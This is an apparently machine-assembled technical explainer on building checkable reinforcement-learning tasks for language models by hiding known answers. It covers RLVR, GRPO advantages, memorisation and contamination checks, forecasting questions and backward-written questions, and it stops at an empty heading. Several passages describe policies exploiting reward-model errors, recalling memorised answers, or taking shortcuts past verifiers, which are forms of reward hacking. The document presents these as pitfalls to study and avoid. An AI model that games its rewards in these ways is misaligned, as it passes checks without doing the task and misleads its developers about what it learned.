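# Building Checkable Training Tasks by Withholding What the Builder Already Knows

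## How hiding a known answer creates a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models have learned to predict the text of books and web pages. The model in training is called the *policy* because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*, and its score is the *reward*.

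Pretraining needs no grader, because the model's prediction can be compared with the actual next word of the document. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes its own text, often text that nobody has written before, and without a score the training procedure cannot tell which of two attempts to encourage. For several years, that score usually came from a second model, the reward model, which developers trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. This works for tone and helpfulness, but reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained against one for long enough tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, gives this as a reason for not using such models in its training on mathematics, code and logic.

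Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a check against a known result. The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024). A correct answer earned 10 and anything else earned 0, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with a stored answer, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a short program could test. DeepSeek-AI then ran the same kind of training at a much larger scale, rewarding only a correct final answer and a prescribed layout. Its model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

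A *verifier* turns a rollout into a reward. It can be a string match, a set of software tests, or a *judge*, which is another language model that grades the rollout. Outside mathematics and code, problems that a simple verifier can check are scarce. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at real exam questions and found that a simple rule could check 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects. Proofs, diagnoses and long explanations mostly can't be checked this way, and dataset builders have typically thrown them away, as Lu, Acuna and colleagues note in *Golden Goose* (2026). The shortage also affects code, though less severely. In one collection of about 1.66 million machine-written programming problems, only 380,000 ended up with usable tests. Specialist fields tend to have plenty of raw documents but few questions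 with checkable answers, as *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) describes. Writing the questions by hand is slow and expensive.

### Knowing the answer without being able to find it

A *task builder*, which may be a person or a program, can create a training task by hiding an answer it already knows and asking the policy to recover it. The verifier can then check the policy's response against the hidden answer. The builder doesn't need to be able to work out the answer, just as someone who tears the last chapter out of a detective novel can mark other people's guesses about the murderer without being good at detection. People have written down facts that could serve as answers in every field that has a literature, so this method might provide rewards beyond mathematics and code.

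*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles. As "Challenger", the model reads a document and writes a question and its answer. As "Reasoner", it tries to answer the question without the document. Both roles share the same weights, so the Challenger's only advantage is access to the document. This training raised the average benchmark scores of four small base models by 5.7 to 11.9 points. Improvement was limited when the Challenger had to invent questions without documents.

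The hidden fact can come from a dataset as well as from prose. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes tasks for models that operate ordinary software, including one in medical imaging. The dataset for that task records where the tumour is, so a judge that might never have found the tumour in the scan can still grade the answer.

A reference answer helps a judge, but how much depends on the instructions that come with it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with those of human annotators. With the researchers' own prompt and no reference answer, the judges agreed with the humans 73.7% of the time. With a reference answer from a stronger model and explicit directions for using it, agreement rose to 79.1%. With an older prompt that included the same kind of reference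 but little guidance, agreement was only 74.0%.

A withheld-answer task has a visible part $x$, a withheld target $t$ and a scoring rule $R$. The policy receives $x$ and produces a rollout $y$. The verifier, which also has access to $t$, returns the reward $R(x, t, y)$. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same notation to contrast this with an ordinary reward model, which has to compute its score from $x$ and $y$ alone.

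By this definition, doing nothing should score 0 and submitting the target itself should score 1, which gives a simple check on the scoring rule. The pipeline in *UI-Mate* (2026), which generates tasks for models that operate graphical interfaces, enforces both conditions on every task. A separate stage then tries to break the scoring rule, since a rule can meet both conditions and still measure something other than whether the instruction was carried out.

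### One passage, three tasks

Lu and colleagues illustrate their method with a textbook question. Ammonia solution goes into copper sulfate solution, a solid forms, and the liquid turns dark blue. Why? The worked answer has three steps:

1. Ammonia reacts with water and releases hydroxide: NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻
2. Hydroxide and copper ions form solid copper hydroxide: Cu²⁺ + 2OH⁻ → Cu(OH)₂
3. More ammonia dissolves the solid and leaves a dark blue ion: Cu(OH)₂ + 4NH₃ → [Cu(NH₃)₄]²⁺ + 2OH⁻

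A simple rule cannot grade a free explanation of all this. It can grade pieces of it.

The builder can start with the answer, choosing a fact on the page, such as the formula [Cu(NH₃)₄]²⁺, and writing a question for it: which ion turns the solution dark blue when there is plenty of ammonia? The question is visible, and the formula is the target. A string match is enough for scoring if it tolerates different ways of typing the formula. A question about how many ammonia molecules surround each copper ion would be even easier to mark, but also much easier to guess.

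Another option is to remove part of the passage and show the policy the rest. If the first equation is removed, the policy has to work out where the hydroxide in the next line came from, and the target is the missing equation. Lu and colleagues turn the gap into a multiple-choice question, so their verifier only has to compare the chosen option with the correct one.

The last option doesn't require the builder to write a question. The builder stops the passage after the copper hydroxide appears and has the policy predict what comes next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rewarding the policy for predicting the next one correctly. Whole sentences are harder to check, because there are many correct ways to write that the solid dissolves, and the textbook contains only one of them.

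For long targets, a builder can measure how well a model predicts the real text given the policy's output, instead of checking for a match. The *log-likelihood* of a text is the sum, over its tokens, of the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. It is zero for perfect prediction and more negative for worse prediction. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

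### Eight attempts and their average

A single reward is hard to interpret. One success could mean that the policy did something clever or that the task was trivial. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with this by having the policy attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Each rollout gets an *advantage*:

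$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Training makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy tries the missing ammonia equation eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, the average is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Other outcomes for a group of eight look like this:

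| Correct rollouts | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

(The exact values depend on which formula for the standard deviation the software uses, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight would turn +1.73 into +1.62.)

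A lone success in a group of failures gets a large advantage, which is sensible because it is the only evidence about what works. In the top and bottom rows, where all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward, even though generating the rollouts took just as much compute.

How often a group of rollouts gives useful, mixed results depends on the task's difficulty. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $K$ has mixed results with probability $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$, the expression that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses. For groups of eight, this probability is 99% when the policy solves the task half the time, 57% when its success rate is 10%, and under 8% when its success rate is 1%.

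Builders therefore try to keep tasks at medium difficulty. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) discards prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding that step, the last of several changes, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. Liu and colleagues reward their Challenger most for questions that the Reasoner gets right half the time.

The shortage of problems is worse than a simple count suggests, because a problem stops being useful once the policy always solves it. Lu and colleagues took a small model that had already been through extensive RLVR and ran it again on its 136,000 training problems. Only about a quarter still produced mixed results.

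### What reinforcement learning adds to an old exercise

Hiding text and asking for it back is much older than RLVR. In 1953, Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze test, which measures how readable a passage is by deleting words at intervals and counting how many a reader can restore. Masked language modelling turned this exercise into a training method, and Google's 2018 BERT model learned largely by guessing words that its developers had hidden in ordinary text. Back-translation, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch brought to neural machine translation in 2016, is closer to starting with an answer and writing a question for it. A machine translates a good sentence out of the language that the system should learn to write, and the system is trained to recover the original. Because the original sentence is the target, the machine's mistakes appear only in the input.

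Those methods train a model to produce the missing text directly, token by token. Under reinforcement learning, the policy can reason first, at length if that helps, and the verifier scores only the result. On the chemistry passage, it can try an equation, check whether the charges balance, and start again if they don't. DeepSeek-AI put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, and during training the responses grew longer and included more checking and revising of earlier steps. Unconstrained reasoning suits withheld-answer tasks because a textbook usually prints the answer without the false starts that led to it. The drawback is that a correct answer earns full reward no matter how the policy reached it.

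### Two questions for the builder

Recovering the target may not require the skill that the builder wants to train. The missing ammonia equation is meant to exercise chemistry, but the line below it contains OH⁻, so a policy could get some way by looking for a balanced equation that produces OH⁻. Similarly, when Lu and colleagues offered only three options, the policy tended to look for flaws in them instead of deriving the missing step. *Hide to Guide* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which the prompt includes an expert's worked solution and the policy can earn the reward by copying from it. Its remedy is to blank out the values and code that give the answer away and leave the outline of the method.

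Strict verifiers do not remove the problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training on Dafny, a programming language whose checker proves that a program meets its specification. The headline success rate overstated real progress, partly because some specifications were too weak and some prompts leaked helper functions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a survey of such failures, notes that a verifiable reward is repeatable and takes few resources to compute, but these properties do not make the check the same as the goal.

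The target is nearly the only good answer for the dark blue ion, provided that the verifier also accepts the name tetraamminecopper(II). But an explanation can be good without matching the target, and each time the verifier rejects a good answer, the policy learns to avoid something it should be doing. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted the errors that judges made when they marked 624 answers against references. The judges were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the hidden answer is therefore good evidence that a response is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

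Comparing an output with the withheld answer becomes less reliable as the range of acceptable answers widens. A missing equation has a handful of equivalent forms, but a missing chapter of a novel could be replaced by very different chapters that might be as good, and a verifier that rewards similarity to the author's version will give most of them low scores. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that had to spot factual errors in summaries of articles. Given one good summary in place of the article, the judge scored 0.552, slightly below its 0.565 with no evidence.

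## Choosing sources the model has not memorised

Hiding part of a document achieves little if the policy can recite that part from pretraining. The verifier gives a recited answer the same score as one the policy worked out, so training rewards recall. A policy that has seen the copper sulfate passage often enough can supply the missing ammonia equation without working out the chemistry.

The damage depends on how well the policy has memorised the source. If it recalls the target in all eight rollouts, the task only wastes compute. A partly memorised source is worse, because training can then reinforce recall. Suppose two rollouts recall the equation while the other six try to derive it and fail. Each recitation gets an advantage of +1.73. Filtering by difficulty won't remove the task, because the filter keeps tasks with mixed results such as two successes in eight.

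### Asking for the rest of the question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for recall by giving models the start of a benchmark problem and letting them continue. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then solved it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

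The researchers cut every problem at 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. The models received the fragment as plain text, without the markers that normally frame a chat, and always chose the most likely next token. From the first 60%, they completed these shares of the problems word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
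| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only 60% of each question, compared with 72.2% when shown the whole question. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it correctly answered only 2% of the partial questions. The newer Qwen3 models behaved much like Qwen2.5. A benchmark's age alone doesn't determine whether models have memorised it, since they could complete hardly any of MinervaMath, an older set.

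### Random rewards that raise scores

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain an odd result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried no information about the right answer, or false information. (The lead author is Rulin Shao, not the Zhihong Shao who introduced GRPO.) The model's score on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose under every reward:

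| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the prescribed box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong answers mostly failed to improve Llama models or OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's open model. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of every model in the study, rewards based on anything other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

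Random rewards can still push a model towards what it was already likely to do, because GRPO clips its updates. Clipping limits how far one round of training can shift a token's probability, commonly to 20% of its starting value in either direction. Under random rewards, the net effect of clipping is to push back tokens whose probabilities have moved outside that range. A token that starts at 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping pushes it back from both sides. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up.

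Both groups accept this mechanism but disagree about what it amplifies. Shao and colleagues think it amplifies a habit of working through problems in Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, against 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code above 90%. Wu and colleagues think it mostly amplifies recall of memorised answers.

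To test this, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that could not have been in anyone's training data. A program starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100, together with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them at random with the four basic operations. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the reward gives credit for being close:

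$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct value and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the correct value is 100 scores about 0.75.

The researchers trained on 700 problems of a given length and kept 300 for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on 5-step problems faded on 10-step problems. The researchers attributed those gains to the model learning the answer format. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

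This is good evidence that Qwen's scores on old benchmarks are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that memorised answers explain all the gain from random rewards. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways, including its graded reward and lack of word problems. Random rewards can also raise scores on uncontaminated problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained OLMo 2 checkpoints on random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. One checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, although the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also report gains outside contaminated settings.

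Random rewards therefore draw out something the model already had, which may be a memorised answer or an underused skill. This makes them a useful control, which the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running. If random rewards raise the score as much as the withheld targets do, the policy has learned very little from the targets.

### Memorised tests and memorised training material

In the Qwen case, the model had memorised the test problems, but Shao and colleagues trained it on a different collection, DeepScaleR. Memorising the test inflates the measured improvement without making the reward less reliable. If the model has memorised the training source, the reward itself is unreliable, and a clean test would show disappointing results. Removing familiar documents from the training tasks doesn't fix a leaked test, so the builder has to check both the training source and the test.

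The timing of the check matters because a test set that seems harmless before reinforcement learning can distort the results afterwards. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K for mathematics and MBPP for code, into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token pretraining run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both groups on clean data, either by GRPO or by imitation of worked answers, and the contaminated models pulled ahead by more than 2 points in every case but one.

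### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is to use text from after the policy's training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. This is why the plan-writing tasks in a later section use books published from 2024 on. Developers don't always publish the cutoff, and asking the model isn't a reliable way to find it. Alibaba gives no official date for Qwen3, and the models give varying answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. For a model with downloadable weights, the release date is a safer limit because the weights can't contain anything later.

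New text can also repeat old material. Anand (2026) notes in *How Much Is Left Matters* that versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. A new textbook will explain copper sulfate much as the old ones did. And when the builder moves to a newer base model, last year's new documents may be in its training data.

Builders can also choose obscure subjects, and those who write questions backward from an answer often start from a little-known person or place. But a subject can be rare on the web and still common in a specialist collection that the developer added to the training data. Anand searched for 15-word stretches from the middle of MATH-500 problems. Among the problems long enough to check, 52.9% had a match in OLMo 2's full training corpus, but only 8.1% had one in a large collection of ordinary web text. A builder who searched only the web text would have missed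 most of the problems that had a match in the full corpus.

Private documents, such as a company's internal reports, are less likely to have been in the pretraining data, but a model trained on them may later reveal what it trained on. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds traces of individual training prompts in a model's behaviour. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses this by limiting each prompt's influence on an update and adding noise. The noise can obscure the differences between rollouts that GRPO learns from.

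Paraphrasing the source is easy but offers weak protection, since the reworded passage still has the same answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that altered copies of test questions can help a model almost as much as clean examples from the same field. Rewording also makes contamination harder to find, because small changes can get past detectors that depend on matching text, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out.

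Changing a fact in the question, such as a quantity, is stronger because the recalled answer becomes wrong and earns no reward. But the builder then has to work out the new answer, which loses the main convenience of hiding a known one. A program can do this for arithmetic, but for a history question the altered answer may simply be false. Having seen the original question may also still help the model. After GRPO, Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models also did better on GSMPlus, an edited version of GSM8K, though the gain was smaller than on GSM8K itself. The researchers interpret this as partly real learning.

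The builder can filter tasks by prompting the policy for the target without the rest of the passage, and dropping the task if the policy answers correctly. This catches famous facts but misses targets that the policy recalls only with a cue, such as an equation it remembers only when it sees the line below. The filter also discards targets that the policy could have inferred by reasoning rather than recall, and the builder has to run it again for every new policy.

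### Questions about events after the cutoff

Forecasting offers the strongest protection against memorisation, because the answer did not exist when the developer collected the training data. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and withheld the answer each article gave.

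The source material was 248,321 articles from five outlets, dated June 2023 to April 2025. One language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote up to three questions per article, each with some background and a short answer taken word for word from the text. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected questions that the article didn't settle and chose the best of the rest. It then rewrote any hints it found that gave the answer away.

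| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written | 744,963 |
| Valid | 295,274 |
| Best one per article | 157,260 |
| Leaks repaired or removed | 150,500 |
| Suitable answer type, such as a name or place | 62,279 |
| Settled after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer, even though the instructions had forbidden it. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a string search caught the rest. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on the same number with the leaks removed improved it, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more.

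During training, the model states an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer is right. A small judge model compares the answer with the target. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Rewarding accuracy alone produced overconfident forecasts that scored below zero on this measure. Rewarding $S$ alone discouraged guessing, and the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. At $q = 0.1$, a correct answer earns only 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01, so a guess that really has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. Adding the point for accuracy raised that average to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

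The model could also read up to five short extracts from old news. Chandak and colleagues took these from monthly snapshots of news sites and excluded anything from the month before a question's resolution date. Search engines are a riskier source, because publishers update pages and the ranking of results can reflect later events. The extracts raised accuracy by 9 to 18 points across the models tested.

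The final test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, all from outlets absent from the training set. The trained 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though less accurate than some other large models. Its stated probabilities also became more reliable on general knowledge and science tests, so the training did more than improve its knowledge of the news.

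The researchers accepted that Qwen3 might already know the outcomes of some 2024 training questions, but they required every test question to resolve after the model's release. Because articles often report events late, the researchers used another model with web search to find when each outcome first became known. Only 64% of the questions passed this check.

One of the training questions asks which country would host the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, but the answer, Brazil, had been public since 2023. The method also depends on short answers, mostly names and places. The researchers left out long forecasts because they didn't know how to grade them.

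### Detecting memorisation after reinforcement learning

A fresh document doesn't stay fresh if the policy trains on it repeatedly, and OpenForecaster8B trained on its questions five times. This is hard to detect because most detectors check whether a text is unusually predictable to the model, but RLVR rewards the policy based on its own outputs and never trains it to reproduce the reference answer.

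*From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed 64 known benchmark problems into 640 training prompts. After training, the model solved 17.0% of those problems and 8.8% of 64 similar ones it had not trained on. Before training, the gap was under 1 point. Tests based on predictability detected little of this contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a short round of GRPO can also hide contamination introduced by earlier fine-tuning.

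*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's internal activity to detect memorised questions. The method blanks out the key information in a question and measures how far the activity shifts, compared with the shift for similar questions. The shift tends to be larger for memorised questions. In the best case, the method caught 46% of the trained problems while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. But the trained problems came from general olympiad collections and the untrained ones from AIME 2026, so the method may partly be detecting a difference in style. Comparing success rates on trained and held-out tasks from the same source is simpler, and a builder can do it without access to the model's internal activity.

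### A worked test for a collection of articles

Suppose a builder has several thousand magazine articles and a policy whose weights came out in April 2025. A reasonable test goes like this:

1. Collect 199 articles from the same magazine that appeared after April 2025, and remove reprints. These are the controls.
2. Take a passage of about 100 words from every article and control. Give the policy the first 40% as plain text, then separately the first 60%.
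3. Have the policy continue with its most likely tokens. Check for an exact match with the real ending, and also compute ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It runs from 0 to 1.
4. At each cut, rank the controls by ROUGE-L. Flag any older article that scores higher than the tenth-highest control.
5. Repeat the test with models from two other developers.

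The cuts stop at 60% because short endings are easy to guess. Anand ran the completion test on seven models with AIME 2025 and 2026 problems. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, and the 2025 problems are newer than four of them. When the models were given the first 60% of a problem, none of their continuations matched the original exactly. At 80%, 8.6% did (6.2% on the 2026 problems alone), often because only a phrase like "Find m+n." remained. For one Qwen model on MATH-500, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75 flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words left, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Anand suggests leaving at least 15 words, and the cuts used here leave 40 or 60 words of a 100-word passage.

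The threshold is set from the controls' scores instead of being fixed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how to choose the false-alarm rate in advance. With $N$ controls and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the control score ranked $\lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$ from the top. For 199 controls and a rate of 5%, that is the tenth-highest score. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if the controls really are new and otherwise resemble the articles under test.

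A false-alarm rate of 5% suits researchers who want to show that a model memorised something, because a false alarm would undermine their claim. For a builder with plenty of articles, keeping a memorised article is worse than discarding a good one. It is therefore sensible to raise the rate to 20%, which moves the threshold to the fortieth control.

Comparison with the other developers' models helps to explain why a passage was flagged. Anand treats a match as specific to one model only when the median ROUGE-L of models from other families is below 0.5. This rule cut the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4% of MATH-500. A passage that every model can complete is still a bad target, whether it is predictable or so famous that they have all memorised it. If the builder can see the model's probabilities, the ratio in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization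 from Generalization* (2026) helps to distinguish predictable passages from memorised ones. It compares how likely the ending is after this beginning with how likely it is in general, so stock phrases get a low ratio.

| Result | What to do with the article |
|---|---|
| Exact match on 15 words or more | Drop it, along with other articles that quote it |
| Flagged, and other models do badly | Drop it |
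| Flagged, and other models do well too | Try a less predictable passage; drop it if the new one also fails |
| Not flagged, but older than the policy | Keep it for now and mark it as uncertain |
| Not flagged, and newer than the policy | Keep it |

The uncertain group needs another check, because failing to recite a text is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised it. Anand found almost no model-specific recall in two models that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math, even though the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Math could complete more than half of MATH-500. The builder can turn the uncertain articles and the controls into the same kind of task and compare the policy's success rates before training. If the policy solves 40% of the older tasks but only 15% of equally difficult new ones, it is probably recalling some of the older material, and the builder should train only on the new articles.

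## Writing a question backward from its answer

Once a builder has sources that the policy can't recite, a simple task to make from them is a question with a short answer. A builder who writes the question first then has to go and find the answer. Working backward avoids this:

1. Pick an answer, such as a person, a year or a formula.
2. Collect facts that lead to it.
3. Write a question from those facts that doesn't name the answer.
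4. Check that nothing else fits the question.

The fourth step matters because the verifier will mark any answer other than the intended one wrong. It is also the hardest step, because the usual way to make a question harder to look up is to make it vaguer, and a vaguer question has more answers that fit.

### Integrals made by differentiating

Differentiating a function is mechanical, but integrating one can be hard, and some integrals can't be written in terms of the usual functions. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) uses this asymmetry to make training problems. Its program writes a random function, such as x sin x, and differentiates it to get sin x + x cos x. The model must then integrate the derivative, and the original function is the withheld answer.

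The verifier marks an answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the problem. An answer of x sin x + 7 passes too, so these problems don't need a unique answer. Most questions written backward have no such check.

Lample and Charton also made problems forward, by writing random functions and keeping the ones that SymPy, a free algebra program, could integrate. Forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their answers 50, while backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21. A short function like x³ sin x has a long integral that a program writing random functions will almost never generate, so the backward method almost never produces that problem.

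The researchers filled part of this gap with integration by parts. If F and G have derivatives f and g, then

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG$$

so a known integral of fG gives the integral of Fg. With F = x and G = −cos x, for example, the known integral of −cos x gives the integral of x sin x, which is sin x − x cos x.

They then trained networks on different mixtures of these problems, by imitation. A problem counted as solved if any of a network's 50 best candidates was correct:

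| Training problems | Solved, forward test | Solved, backward test |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% |

The network trained only on backward problems had learned that integrating makes an expression shorter, which is usually true of backward problems but not of forward ones. This pattern is a *construction artifact*, a regularity that comes from how the builder made the tasks and is absent from the real task. A held-out test made by the same method has the same artifact, so it can't reveal the problem. The forward problems are also a biased sample, because they include only what SymPy can solve, and SymPy solved just 30% of the backward test. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) objects that the training and test problems were too much alike, so even the high scores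 may be inflated.

### Requests written for existing texts

Language models can also write questions that ordinary prose already answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs of requests and responses to predict the request from the response. They then had it write a request for each of 502,133 passages from web pages. For a passage about pruning roses, the model might write "How do I prune roses?"

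Many of the resulting pairs were poor. The researchers had a model rate each pair on a five-point scale, and after two rounds the strictest cutoff left 41,821 pairs. Training on the selected pairs improved the model's ability to follow instructions, while training on unselected pairs didn't, however many they used.

Li and colleagues used the passages as examples to imitate, and imitation doesn't require a unique answer. The passage about roses would work badly as a withheld target, because many other texts would answer the request just as well.

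### Questions for search agents

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. BrowseComp, a standard test for such agents, is a set of questions from OpenAI with short answers that are hard to find. Builders of training questions for these agents mostly start with the answer and work backward to the question.

*OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from a random web page and uses its main subject as the answer. It follows the page's links and has a model pick out related people, places and things. The model writes a question that takes several steps through these connections to answer, then replaces the names with vague descriptions so that the agent can't just search for them.

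The builder keeps a question only if a strong model fails to answer it without searching but answers it correctly when given the collected facts. The first filter is similar to the recall tests for choosing sources, and the second removes questions whose clues don't lead to the answer. Neither filter checks for a second valid answer or measures how much searching the question requires.

### The cheapest route to the answer

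A question can involve a dozen linked facts and still be answerable with a single search. To explain why, *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out how much searching a question can require. It imagines a searcher who knows nothing about the subject, uses only names and details from the question or earlier results, and answers only when the evidence is conclusive.

This searcher doesn't have to confirm every clue. Any set of clues that only the answer satisfies is sufficient. For a given sufficient set, two quantities limit how quick the search can be. One is the number of searches needed to gather evidence for all the clues in the set. The other is the length of the longest chain in which each search needs a detail from the one before. The searcher needs at least as many searches as the larger of the two. But the searcher can use any sufficient set, so the question guarantees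 only as much work as the cheapest one:

$$\text{searches} \ge \min_{P}\ \max\{M(P),\ d(P)\}$$

Here $P$ ranges over the sufficient sets, $M(P)$ is the number of searches needed to find the evidence, and $d(P)$ is the length of the chain.

Suppose a question has twelve clues, and confirming all of them takes at least ten searches. If the searcher needs every clue, the minimum is ten. But if one clue fits only the answer, and a query written from the question's own words brings up a page confirming it, that clue is sufficient by itself. The minimum for the whole question is then one search, however elaborate the other eleven clues are.

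If the question already has a unique answer, adding clues never raises the minimum number needed to identify it, because an extra clue can create new sufficient sets of clues but can't remove any.

An agent may still take a long time to find the quick route. Nobody can compute the quickest route on the open web, because that would mean considering every candidate and every possible query. Deng and colleagues instead look for four common causes of quick routes, then watch how agents solve the questions.

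### Four kinds of shortcut

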